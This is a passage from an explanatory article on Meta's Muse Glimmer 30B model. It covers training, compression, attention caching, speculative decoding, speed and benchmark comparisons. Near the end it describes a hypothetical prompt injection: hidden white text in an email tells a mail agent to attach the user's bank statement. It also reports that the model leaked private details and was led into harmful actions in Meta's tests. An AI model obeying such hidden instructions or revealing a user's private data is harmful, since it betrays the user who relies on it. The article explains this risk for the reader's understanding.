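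The details aren't public, but an invented example shows why this works. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point. A quick attempt takes 500 tokens and is right half the time, while a thorough one takes 3,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. At low strength, with a penalty of 0.2 points per thousand tokens, the quick attempt earns 0.4 points on average and the thorough one 0.3. At high strength, with a penalty of 0.01, the quick attempt earns about 0.5 and the thorough one 0.87. The model therefore learns to be quick at low strength and thorough at high strength.

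Practice at low strength did not make the model worse at high strength, though Meta had worried it would. It also helped keep the reasoning from getting too long. But low-strength practice left fewer attempts at high strength, where the model acquires most of its new abilities, which then carry over to the lower strengths. Meta therefore reserved some problems for the higher strengths and used the rest at all four strengths.

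The results suggest that the training worked, although the benefit of more reasoning does not always justify the extra time. The table shows percentage scores from *Muse Glimmer 30B* for MMLU-ProX (knowledge questions in 29 languages), AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software).

| Reasoning strength | Tokens per MMLU-ProX answer | MMLU-ProX | AIME 2026 | SWE-Bench Verified |
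|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 557 | 76.9 | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| Medium | 1,180 | 79.3 | 89.0 | 75.2 |
| High | 2,453 | 80.1 | 94.7 | 76.0 |
| Xhigh | 3,397 | 80.0 | 93.0 | 75.3 |

Going from low to high adds 25 points in mathematics but only 1.4 in software repair, perhaps because a coding agent can run its program and see what went wrong instead of working everything out first. Xhigh does not improve results on any of the three, although it helps on some agent tasks. In Hindi, performance on agent tasks falls from 59.7% at medium to 53.6% at high.

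High is the default. Users can't switch the reasoning off altogether, according to Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, the page for the compressed version of the model.

### What Meta left out

*Muse Glimmer 30B* doesn't give the size of the teacher, the amount of training text or the computing power used, even in its appendices. If all versions of Muse Spark were built from the same pre-trained model, the teacher was probably as large as Muse Spark 1.2, which has 816 billion parameters, but the report doesn't confirm this.

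When Meta compared possible designs for Muse Glimmer, it assumed 550 training tokens per parameter for the type it eventually chose. If it kept to that ratio, a model with 25 to 30 billion parameters would have needed very roughly 14 to 16 trillion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, pre-training would have taken 2 to 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This excludes the computation used to train Muse Spark, which was presumably far greater.

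Meta also withheld the proportions of each kind of data, the number of synthetic universes and the reinforcement learning algorithm. More importantly for other researchers, it published hardly any comparisons showing how much each stage contributed. Another lab with a strong teacher could follow the outline, but it would have to work out most of the settings itself.

The technical report also doesn't say where Meta got the training data. The model's download page mentions public data, data from third parties and "information from Meta's products and services", but doesn't specify which products, or whether the information includes people's posts or their messages to Meta's assistant.

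## How does a 30-billion-parameter model run on one consumer machine?

At full precision, Muse Glimmer is too big for any consumer graphics card. Its language model has about 27.8 billion parameters, which take up 55.7 GB in the standard BF16 format, at two bytes each. The image-processing part has another 1.8 billion parameters. *Muse Glimmer 30B* treats 32 GB as the practical ceiling for consumer hardware, and Meta also wanted a version for 24 GB cards.

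To run quickly, the model's weights have to fit in the graphics card's memory, because the model uses practically all of them to generate each token. Meta's smallest version takes up 16.8 GB and generates about 75 tokens a second on an Nvidia RTX 5090, so the card reads roughly 1.2 terabytes of weights every second. If some weights spill into the computer's ordinary memory, the model still runs, but much more slowly.

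Smaller weights also make the model faster. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives speeds for the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer whose memory is large but fairly slow to read. The model generated 4.4 tokens a second at full precision and 12.1 with roughly 4-bit weights.

### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose four neighbouring weights are 0.41, −0.13, 0.07 and −0.28. We can store one scale for the group, 0.41 / 7 ≈ 0.0586, and a whole number between −7 and 7 for each weight: 7, −2, 1 and −5. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.41, −0.12, 0.06 and −0.29, which are close to the originals. Each whole number needs only four bits instead of 16.

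This works badly if one weight is much larger than its neighbours. If the first weight were 2.0 instead of 0.41, the scale would be 0.286, and −0.13 and 0.07 would both round to 0. Smaller groups limit the damage, but the scales then take up more memory. Rounding also harms some parts of a model much more than others, so it makes sense to give the more sensitive parts five or six bits.

For this reason, the "4-bit" versions of Muse Glimmer are larger than the 13.9 GB that exactly four bits per weight would take. The 16.8 GB version uses about 4.8 bits per weight. The other, at 19.7 GB, uses about 5.6, which is closer to six bits than four.

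Meta compared many ways of compressing the model by how much they increased its loss on text and code it hadn't seen in training. The smaller version, which used the least memory, follows a popular recipe from llama.cpp, a free program for running models locally, with minor changes. Meta made the larger version, which had the lowest loss, with EvoPress, an evolutionary search method. EvoPress repeatedly changes how many bits each part of the model gets, within a fixed total size, and keeps the variants whose output stays closest to the original's. Of the 418 parts the search covered, 51 got four bits, 130 got five and 237 got six.

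Meta then tested the candidates on 15 benchmarks. Average accuracy was 75.7% at full precision, 75.6% for the larger version and 74.8% for the smaller one. A rival format designed for Nvidia's newest cards scored lowest, at 74.4%. The average response stayed at around 11,000 tokens in every version, which matters because heavy compression can make a model reason for longer and so lose some of the gain in speed.

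These losses are small, but Meta published only the averages, which could hide a larger drop on one kind of task. AtomicChat makes its own compressed versions, and its page *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* reports a token-by-token comparison with the original. The 16 GB version's first choice for the next token matched the original's in 94.6% of cases on ordinary text and 95.4% in agent dialogues. They differ about once in 20 tokens, but many of these differences are probably near ties between two acceptable words, since accuracy would otherwise fall much further.

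AtomicChat also found that the probabilities diverged nearly five times as much in agent dialogues as in ordinary text. It attributes this to agent dialogues being so predictable that the model is very confident, so even small shifts produce a large divergence. This is a reason to test a compressed version on real agent tasks before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the compressed version fails at them.

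### Why Meta chose a dense model

Muse Glimmer is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many other recent models, including Muse Spark Open, are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the router picks them for the next token.

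A mixture-of-experts model with 28 billion parameters might use 3.5 billion of them per token. It would take up as much memory as a dense model of the same size but do an eighth of the computation. During training, its developer could use the saved computation to process more text, but would have to test whether the extra text makes up for the smaller number of active parameters.

Meta tested this by training a series of progressively larger models in each of three designs: a dense one and two mixture-of-experts ones, with one in eight and one in 16 experts active. It used the results to predict how good a full-sized model of each design would be if it had to fit in 32 GB. The mixture-of-experts models would have needed 2 to 2.5 times as much computing power to match the dense one, even though Meta had planned to train them on more text, at 2,800 and 6,000 tokens per parameter against 550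 for the dense model.

Meta's choice of a dense model fits the formula in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), given that Muse Glimmer's pre-training probably took 2 to 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, which reports on more than 280 trained models, concludes that mixture-of-experts models can be better even when memory is the limit, but the formula's result depends on the training budget. For a 24 GB card, the best choice is 16 experts at 10²¹ operations, four at 10²², and a dense model at 10²³ and above. With 80 GB, a dense model is best at 10²⁴.

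A likely reason is that a small training budget isn't enough to train all the parameters of a dense model properly, whereas with a very large budget the main limit is how much the model can do with each gigabyte of memory. The evidence is only rough, because Ludziejewski and colleagues assumed 16-bit weights and none of their models had more than 5 billion parameters.

Meta's test measured quality for a given amount of training compute, not speed on a home computer. A mixture-of-experts model reads only the chosen experts for each token, so it generates text considerably faster than a dense model of the same size. In GitButler's *Local Model Performance on an M5 Max*, Qwen3-Coder, a mixture-of-experts model about the size of Muse Glimmer, typically answered quick factual questions in 0.6 seconds on a new MacBook, while Muse Glimmer took 5.3 seconds. Qwen3-Coder was faster partly because it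 doesn't reason before it answers, but Muse Glimmer would be slower even without reasoning because it is a dense model.

### Keeping the cache small

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. When it writes a token, it draws on the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, every token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents what a token is looking for, the key what it has to offer, and the value its content. The model compares the current token's query q with the key kⱼ of each earlier token and mixes the values vⱼ accordingly:

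output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, with w = softmax(q · k / √128)

Softmax also turns logits into probabilities. 128 is the length of each list. In "The vet phoned her brother because she", the query for "she" should match the key for "vet" well, so the value for "vet" gets a large weight.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model keeps them in memory in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the text, and an agent that works through a mailbox for an hour can accumulate a lot of text.

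Each layer of Muse Glimmer makes 32 such comparisons in parallel, with 32 different queries, in units called heads. In the original design of attention, each head also has its own keys and values. With that design, the cache for Muse Glimmer's 52 layers and its full context of 131,072 tokens would need:

52 layers × 131,072 tokens × 32 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes ≈ 112 GB

Without any reduction, the key-value cache would be twice the size of the uncompressed weights. One of the two ways Meta reduced it was grouped-query attention, in which 16 query heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer therefore stores two sets instead of 32, which brings the cache down to 7 GB.

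With sliding windows, 39 of the 52 layers consider only the latest 2,048 tokens and can discard everything older. The other 13, the global layers, keep the full text:

- Global layers: 13 × 131,072 × 2 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.74 GB
- Local layers: 39 × 2,048 × 2 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.08 GB

The total is about 1.8 GB. The local layers can still use older text indirectly. For example, if a global layer retrieves a date from an email 50,000 tokens back, the local layers after it can use that date.

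The text of *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives three local layers for each global one, as does Meta's download page, and PyTorch's *Fast, On Device Agentic AI with Muse Glimmer on ExecuTorch* (2026) lists 13 global and 39 local layers. The architecture table in *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives two local layers for each global one, but this seems to be a misprint. The model's 52 layers also wouldn't divide evenly into groups of two local layers and one global layer.

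Meta tried to shrink the cache further by storing one list for both the key and value in the global layers, which would have halved it. This made the model worse on long-context tests. A variant with twice as many heads, which saved no memory, also did worse, so Meta dropped the idea.

An independent test suggests that the cache is this small. Morishige (2026), in *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark*, found room for 4.8 million tokens in the 76.6 GiB available for the cache. That is about 17 kilobytes per token, not far above the 13 kilobytes calculated above for the global layers. The same machine had room for 2.1 million tokens with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and 0.76 million with Google's Gemma4-31B.

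In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka also calls the small cache the model's most striking feature, but notes that both rivals support contexts twice as long.

The table shows the total that has to fit in the card's memory, using the file sizes from Meta's download page and the cache at its full length.

| Component | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16.8 GB | 19.7 GB |
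| Image encoder | 1.4 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Drafter (for speed) | 1.6 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Key-value cache | 1.8 GB | 1.8 GB |
| Total | 21.6 GB | 24.5 GB |

The calculations also need some working memory, so the smaller version fits on a 24 GB card with little to spare, and the larger one needs a 32 GB card.

The setup that Meta suggests for llama.cpp can easily waste context because it divides the 131,072 tokens between four simultaneous requests, leaving 32,768 for each. If the model's reasoning fills that space, the user gets neither an answer nor an error message.

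### Guessing several tokens at once

The drafter in the table is for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and Muse Glimmer checks them all together. This saves time because a graphics card spends most of its time reading weights, not calculating with them. Checking 16 tokens takes little longer than writing one, since the card reads the weights only once in either case.

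Suppose Muse Glimmer would generate "moved to Thursday at eight", but the drafter predicts "moved to Thursday at seven". Muse Glimmer accepts the first four words and replaces "seven" with "eight", producing five words from one reading of the weights. It discards anything the drafter predicted after "seven", since those predictions followed a wrong word.

In greedy decoding, the model always picks its most likely token, so it accepts a guess only if it matches that token, as *DynaDFlash* (2026) explains. The output is then the same as without a drafter. Usually, though, models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. The standard rule in that case is to accept a guess with probability min(1, p / q), where p is the main model's probability for the token and q is the drafter's.

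For the soup that was too hot, salty or thin, suppose the main model gives these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the drafter gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The drafter guesses "hot" too often, so the main model accepts that guess only 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% of the time. When it rejects "hot", it picks a word that the drafter underrates, which here can only be "salty". "Hot" then comes up with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and "salty" with 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. These match the main model's own probabilities, so a bad drafter slows the output without making it worse.

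Older drafters guess tokens one at a time, so long guesses take a long time. Meta used a newer method from *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026), in which the drafter fills in 15 blanks at once. The drafter has only five layers, but it also receives intermediate results from five layers of the main model, and these results already contain hints about the tokens to come. Meta trained its drafter on Muse Glimmer's own answers and took account of each token's position, because an early mistake makes the rest of the guess useless.

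Chen and colleagues give a simple formula for the result:

time per token = (time to draft + time to check) / τ

Here τ is the average number of tokens gained per round, including the one the main model adds. For another model with this kind of drafter, *DScale* (2026) found that drafting took about 13% as long as checking. If the same holds for Muse Glimmer, and checking takes as long as normally writing one token, then a threefold speedup requires a τ of about 3.4. The main model would accept only two or three of the 15 guesses in a typical round.

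Chen and colleagues report speed gains of up to 6.1 times for the smaller model Qwen3-8B, but the gains were smaller with random sampling. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the gain fell from 5.6 to 3.6 times. Meta measured Muse Glimmer's speed with greedy decoding but recommends random sampling for actual use, so users should probably expect somewhat smaller gains than Meta reports.

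### How fast it runs

Meta measured 74.9 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 without the drafter and 233.4 with it. The table compares these speeds with other single-user measurements. Only the figures from AtomicChat and Morishige are clearly independent, because LMSYS was Meta's launch partner and PyTorch, a software project that began at Meta, published its results on launch day.

| Machine | Measured by | Tokens/s without drafter | With drafter | Gain |
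|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Meta | 74.9 | 233.4 | 3.1× |
| RTX 5090 | LMSYS, Nvidia's 4-bit format | 63.9 | 236.4 | 3.7× |
| RTX 5090 | LMSYS, llama.cpp's 4-bit format | 72.6 | 140.7 | 1.9× |
| RTX 5090 | AtomicChat | 39.6 | 71.8 | 1.8× |
| MacBook, M5 Max | Meta | 26.6 | 50.2 | 1.9× |
| MacBook, M4 Max | Meta | 23.7 | 37.8 | 1.6× |
| Mac, M5 Pro | PyTorch | 21.6 | 33.0 | 1.5× |
| DGX Spark | LMSYS | 12.1 | 36.4 | 3.0× |
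| DGX Spark | Morishige | 11.2 | 23.7 | 2.1× |

Meta's speed figure without the drafter seems reliable. LMSYS got nearly the same result on the RTX 5090, and a third-party conversion for Apple computers, *Muse-Glimmer-30B (text decoder)*, reached 26.7 tokens a second on an M4 Max. AtomicChat's much lower figure is for its own compressed version, which may take longer to unpack.

The drafter's speedup is less certain. On the same card it ranges from 1.8 to 3.7 times, depending on the software, the format of the weights, and probably the text. Hugging Face found the drafter especially good at structured output such as code, which is easier to guess than prose. Morishige got no speedup in llama.cpp in the first days after the release. The page for another compressed version, *Muse Glimmer 30B TQ3 4S*, reports a speedup of only about 20% on an older RTX 3090.

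The drafter also doesn't speed up the reading of a prompt, and AtomicChat found that it made this step 18% slower. The third-party conversion read 269 tokens a second on the M4 Max, so 20,000 tokens of documents would take about 74 seconds to read before the answer began.

Even the Macs generate text faster than most people read, but much of the output is reasoning that the user has to wait for. In Meta's benchmark tests, the smaller version averaged 10,774 tokens per response. A response of that length takes 46 seconds at Meta's speed for the RTX 5090, about three and a half minutes on the M5 Max, and seven and a half minutes on Morishige's DGX Spark.

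Simple requests can also be slow because users can't switch the reasoning off. Morishige asked for a description of Japan's capital in at most 50 characters and waited 90 seconds for a 21-character answer. The same request took 36 seconds at low reasoning strength. Gemma4-31B generated about 60% as many tokens per second as Muse Glimmer but finished four easy questions in 42 seconds, compared with 203 for Muse Glimmer, because it didn't reason first.

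Muse Glimmer compares more favourably with other local models on agent work. In GitButler's test on an M5 Max, it took 85 seconds on average to fix a bug in a small program, while five other local models took between 1.8 and 3.4 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in a data centre, took 13 seconds.

Nvidia advertises a much higher figure of 20,000 tokens a second on a single graphics processor (GPU). That probably adds up many simultaneous requests or counts tokens read from prompts. It can't be the speed one user gets, since LMSYS measured only about 309 tokens a second for one user on a B300, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

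### What "a single consumer GPU" leaves out

Most consumer graphics cards have 8 to 16 GB of memory, too little for either of Meta's versions. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists only one consumer card as supported hardware, the 32 GB RTX 5090, which is the top of Nvidia's consumer range. Older high-end cards with 24 GB also work, as the RTX 3090 test shows.

Even an RTX 5090 can run out of memory, depending on which files are used. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a guide for vLLM, another program for running models, describes a test of a 25.4 GB version. It used 28.8 GB of the card's memory and crashed when an uncompressed 5.1 GB drafter was added. With a second RTX 5090, it ran at about 240 tokens a second. LMSYS fitted the same drafter on a single card by using an 18 GB version of the model.

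Macs share one pool of memory between the graphics processor and everything else, so 24 GB is too little in practice. LM Studio, an app for running local models, lists 26 GB as the minimum. GitButler's MacBook had 128 GB and cost about $5,000, although the author notes that 32 GB would be enough for Muse Glimmer. PCs with shared memory are another option. AMD reports up to 24 tokens a second with the drafter on its Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor, though Notebookcheck says AMD labels this figure as preliminary.

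Owners of smaller cards can compress the model further. According to Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer*, a 2-bit version needs 12 to 14 GB, but quality falls quickly at that level. In ordinary text, AtomicChat's smallest version, at 9.3 GB, ranked the same token as most likely as the original did only 80% of the time.

Adapting the model takes more hardware than running it. Hugging Face recommends eight 80 GB data-centre cards to retrain all the weights, or one such card for a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights. Unsloth says its software can fine-tune the model on a single 24 GB card. A hospital that wanted to train Muse Glimmer on its discharge letters could therefore start with a PC containing one 24 GB card, but would need to rent or buy a server to retrain the whole model.

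## How well does Muse Glimmer perform?

When it came out, Muse Glimmer was clearly better than Google's Gemma4-31B and about level with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, the two open-weight models of similar size that Meta compared it with. It was especially good at calling tools but weaker at office work and operating a computer. Within a week, Alibaba had a much stronger model of the same size.

### Meta's comparison with two rivals

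Meta's download page gives results for 22 capability tests, not counting those for privacy and security. Muse Glimmer comes first in 12, Qwen in eight and Gemma in two. Muse Glimmer beats Gemma in 19 of the 22 tests, but beats Qwen in only 12.

The table shows ten of the tests. Meta ran some of them and took other results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The scores are percentages, except in the last row, which uses Elo ratings, as in chess.

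| Test | What the model has to do | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma4-31B | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPAtlas | Answer queries using tools such as GitHub and Notion | 75.5 | 62.5 | 54.2 | Meta |
| DeepSearchQA | Research hard questions on the web | 74.6 | 71.1 | 61.7 | Meta |
| τ³-Banking | Serve bank customers by finding the right rules | 23.5 | 16.7 | 15.1 | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-LCR | Reason across several long documents | 80.0 | 73.3 | 68.3 | Artificial Analysis |
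| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve problems in existing software | 51.2 | 50.2 | 36.9 | Meta |
| AIME 2026 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 94.7 | 94.1 | 89.2 | Each developer |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 83.5 | 84.2 | 85.7 | Artificial Analysis |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 65.9 | 75.6 | 58.5 | Meta |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks on a command line | 51.7 | 60.7 | 43.4 | Artificial Analysis |
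| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce reports and other professional work | 953 | 1141 | 811 | Artificial Analysis |

Muse Glimmer's biggest lead is on MCPAtlas, which gives the model access to more than 20 tool servers. A task might involve finding a project on GitHub and checking the notes about it in Notion. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks the final answer against a list of facts it should contain.

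Muse Glimmer's largest percentage deficit is on OSWorld-Verified. This benchmark gives a model only screenshots of a Linux desktop and at most 200 steps to complete a task by clicking, scrolling and typing. A program then checks the state of the machine. Muse Glimmer locates items on a screen about as well as Qwen, scoring 75.4% to Qwen's 76.1% on ScreenSpot Pro, which tests whether a model can find a particular button or menu in a screenshot. It is also well behind on Terminal-Bench, which is entirely text-based. Its problem on OSWorld-Verified is therefore more likely to be choosing the next action than locating items on the screen.

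GDPval has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, and the model has to deliver finished files. By the usual Elo formula, a 188-point gap means judges would prefer Qwen's work about three times in four.

Many of the other differences are too small to mean much. Five of Muse Glimmer's 12 wins are by a point or less. AIME has only 30 questions, so the 0.6-point lead there is about a fifth of a question. Muse Glimmer and Qwen are effectively tied in software engineering, with Muse Glimmer a point ahead on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.2 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified.

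Muse Glimmer's lead in long-context work is also less secure than it looks. Its 6.7-point lead on AA-LCR amounts to about seven of 100 questions, and a different set of 100 could easily produce a different gap. On BEAM, which tests recall of details from conversations of 128,000 tokens, it is only 2.1 points ahead of Qwen. The MCPAtlas result is much more reliable, with a 13-point lead across 500 tasks.

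Even where Muse Glimmer leads, it may not be reliable enough to work alone. It has the best score of the three on τ³-Banking but fails more than three quarters of the tasks.

In languages other than English, Muse Glimmer outperforms Qwen and Gemma on agent tasks, but Gemma is slightly better at translation and multilingual knowledge questions. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that the model averages 60.4% on a version of the agent test GAIA2 in ten of these languages, against 45.0% for Qwen and 37.5% for Gemma. Muse Glimmer comes first in all ten, although its score falls from 73.7% in English to 50.0% in Japanese.

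### How far to trust the comparison

Muse Glimmer leads in nine of the 14 tests that Meta ran, but in only three of the eight for which Artificial Analysis supplied the results. This difference is a reason to give the independent results more weight. It doesn't prove that Meta favoured its own model, because Meta ran most of the tests of tool use, and it designed Muse Glimmer for tool use.

In four of those 14 rows, Meta used a score published by a rival's developer instead of running the test on every model. Each gap is about a point, so a small difference in how the companies ran the tests could reverse the order.

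The set-up can affect scores far more than that. Agents run inside a program called a harness, which gives them tools and passes back the results. Meta used the same interface for Muse Glimmer and Qwen on OSWorld, but a different one for Gemma. Qwen3.6-27B scored 75.6% in Meta's test, while Alibaba's Qwen team reports only 63.9%, so Meta's set-up evidently did not put Qwen at a disadvantage. With the lower figure, Muse Glimmer would have been two points ahead of Qwen instead of nearly ten behind.

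The GAIA2 results are more puzzling. In Meta's main comparison, Muse Glimmer scores 43.3%, only 3.3 points more than Qwen. In the multilingual comparison, Muse Glimmer scores 73.7% in English and Qwen scores 56.6%, a lead of 17 points. The multilingual version leaves out one of the five categories, which tests timing, but that alone can't explain Muse Glimmer's higher score. If the categories are the same size, Muse Glimmer would have scored 59% overall even with a zero on timing. The harness or the grading must also have differed, and Meta doesn't explain how.

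Meta's main GAIA2 test and another agent test, WildClawBench, both use a harness called OpenClaw. The appendices of *Muse Glimmer 30B* show that Meta trained the model on examples in OpenClaw's format. This makes sense because people will probably use the model with OpenClaw, but it gives Muse Glimmer an advantage that may not carry over to other harnesses. GAIA2's tasks also resemble Muse Glimmer's training tasks, which used simulated mailboxes and calendars.

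Meta ran Muse Glimmer at the "high" reasoning strength. At "xhigh", its score rises to 69.7% on OSWorld and 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, both still behind Qwen. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Muse Glimmer leads Gemma by 0.2 points at "high", but its score falls from 43.6% to 39.2% at "xhigh".

It is hard to judge whether test questions leaked into the training data. Meta says it screened every benchmark and removed test material from the pre-training text, but it doesn't describe the method or report how much it found. Questions from AIME 2026 are less likely to have leaked than those from GPQA and the original SWE-Bench, which have been public since 2023. The AIME competition took place after the model's pre-training data ends on 4 January 2026.

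Comparisons published by other companies also need careful reading. Qwen's page for its newer model lists Muse Glimmer at 75.8% on OmniDocBench, a test of reading complicated documents, and Qwen3.6-27B at 89.4%. The Muse Glimmer score is identical to the one Meta reported using a modified scoring formula. Under that formula, Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.8%, so the real gap is probably closer to two points than to 14.

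### What outside testers found

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. *Muse Glimmer: Benchmarks and Analysis* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Muse Glimmer a release-day score of 35, compared with 38 for Qwen3.6-27B, 30 for Gemma, and 14 for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous open model. Muse Glimmer was also about level with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with roughly 33 times as many parameters. These results fit Meta's own quite well if we discount the narrow wins.

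Artificial Analysis also found that when Muse Glimmer fails to answer a factual question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 82% of the time instead of declining to answer. Meta's table doesn't cover this weakness. The rate is 49% for Qwen3.6-27B, while Gemma's is higher than Muse Glimmer's. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and Muse Glimmer scores −33. These figures imply that it answers about 27% of the questions correctly and 60% incorrectly, and declines to answer 13%.

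Muse Glimmer is no worse than its peers at recalling the answers, so the problem is overconfidence. An agent that can search the web or the user's files can avoid some of these errors, but only if it detects when it needs to look something up.

Developers' early impressions were favourable but based on brief trials. Willison asked an 18 GB version for a drawing of a pelican, and found that all the pieces were there but "pretty jumbled together". The model gave a detailed description of a photograph of two pelicans on rocks. He also asked it to explore the code of Datasette, his own database software, and explain how users log in. It produced an explanation after a long series of tool calls, but he didn't grade it. He most liked the model's size, which leaves room for other programs on a machine with 32 GB of memory.

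Raschka called Muse Glimmer "a solid model, particularly for agentic workflows", and noted that it scored mostly ahead of Qwen3.6 in Meta's tests but slightly behind it on the independent index.

People who test the model themselves can easily underestimate it, because automatic tests count it as a mistake when the model runs out of context and returns nothing. Meta advises giving each request the full 131,072 tokens.

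### How newer models compare

Muse Glimmer stayed near the top of its class for about a week. On 17 August, Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called Alibaba's new model "truly astonishing". Qwen 3.8 27B has slightly fewer parameters than Muse Glimmer but scored 17 points higher, only five points behind Meta's flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. These scores are comparable because they all date from between 6 August, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1.1 of the index, and 4 September, when version 4.2 followed.

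By 25 November, Muse Glimmer's score on the same index had fallen to 6, while the median for small open-weight models was 12. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests with harder ones in version 5 of the index, which it released on 27 October. Most of the new index uses private questions that developers can't train on.

The comparison group seems to have changed as well. The vendor Qubrid recorded an earlier ranking in which Muse Glimmer was fifth of 140 small models and the median score was 9. The median has since risen even though the tests got harder, which suggests that Artificial Analysis re-tested mainly newer models. "Below the median" therefore probably means below the median of recent competitors.

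Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which is better for comparing models over time. It estimates each model's general ability from all the company's tests, adjusting for the tests' difficulty. The table gives scores as of early December 2026 from the company's German-language ranking of small open-weight models, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Active per token | Progress Index |
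|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4 35B A3B | Alibaba | 35 billion | 3 billion | 300 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 26 billion | 5.4 billion | 300 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige | 33 billion | All | 299 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | Institute of Foundation Models | 36 billion | 4 billion | 275 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | Institute of Foundation Models | 32 billion | All | 273 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | All | 268 |
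| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | OpenBMB | 15 billion | 2.8 billion | 264 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31 billion | All | 253 |

Qwen3.8 27B ranks fourth but has no score in the December list. In the 20 November version of the same ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, Qwen3.8 27B scored 303 and Muse Glimmer 267. Muse Glimmer is now seventh if Qwen3.8 27B is counted, still ahead of Gemma but well behind the leaders.

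The two leading models are also attractive for home use. They have so few active parameters that they should run much faster than Muse Glimmer on the same machine. Inkling 2 Mini would also need less memory for its weights if compressed to the same degree.

Muse Glimmer's remaining advantage over Qwen3.8 is that it uses fewer tokens and less time. It wrote 39.5 million tokens over the Intelligence Index and took 4.8 minutes per task. At its highest reasoning setting, Qwen3.8 wrote 128 million tokens and took 28.8 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Qwen3.8 also scored higher, with 20 to Muse Glimmer's 6.

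Because the two models are about the same size, generating three times as many tokens takes roughly three times as long on a home computer. Users can switch off Qwen's reasoning. It then scores 10 on the Intelligence Index, still higher than Muse Glimmer, but 262 on the Progress Index, slightly below Muse Glimmer's 267. Even without reasoning, Qwen took 13.3 minutes per task. Muse Glimmer may still be the better choice of the two for short jobs where speed matters more than quality.

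### Adoption

Few companies offer Muse Glimmer as an online service. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis listed two, Together AI and DeepInfra, compared with ten each for Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B. A third, Modular, had joined by early December. Meta did not offer the model through its paid service at launch. The number of hosts is an imperfect measure of popularity for a model meant to be run at home, but the two rivals are also meant for home use and had far more hosts.

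Outside developers adapted the model quickly. It had llama.cpp support on the day of release, and Unsloth, AtomicChat and others published their own versions. Most of these were compressed or converted copies rather than models with further training.

Willison welcomed Muse Glimmer in August, but in an article on 3 November he described using a small model on his laptop, Qwen 3.8 27B, to interpret the weights of other models.

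## Can Muse Glimmer be trusted with private information?

People who run Muse Glimmer at home can keep Meta from seeing their data. But the agent may still reveal private information to other people, and an attacker may trick it into doing so. In Meta's own tests, Muse Glimmer revealed about a quarter of the personal details it should have withheld, and a persistent attacker got it to do something harmful in 28% of scenarios.

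### An email about a piano

Suppose Marta is selling her piano and lets Muse Glimmer read her email and calendar and answer her messages. A stranger asks when he can come and see the piano. The agent finds that Marta is free on Thursday evening, has an appointment at a cancer clinic on Friday, and will be in Spain all next week.

A good reply offers Thursday evening and leaves out that Marta is at the clinic on Friday and away next week. Including those details would tell a stranger about her illness and her empty flat. Meta learns nothing in either case because the model runs on Marta's computer, but running it locally doesn't prevent the email from revealing her private information to the stranger.

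The stranger may also be a thief. He could use white text on a white background to hide an instruction in his email that Marta wouldn't see but the agent would read, such as to attach her latest bank statement to confirm the viewing. This is a prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material an agent reads and meant to make it act against its user.

Even keeping the data away from companies depends on the other software Marta uses. Her email provider still holds her mailbox. The agent program, such as OpenClaw, is separate from the model, so she could connect it to a model in a data centre instead. If she uses Muse Glimmer through a hosting company such as Together AI, her emails go to that company.

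Privacy can also depend on network settings. The commands on Meta's download page make llama.cpp accept connections only from the same computer, but those for another app, Unsloth Studio, let other devices on the network connect to it.

### Teaching a model what to share

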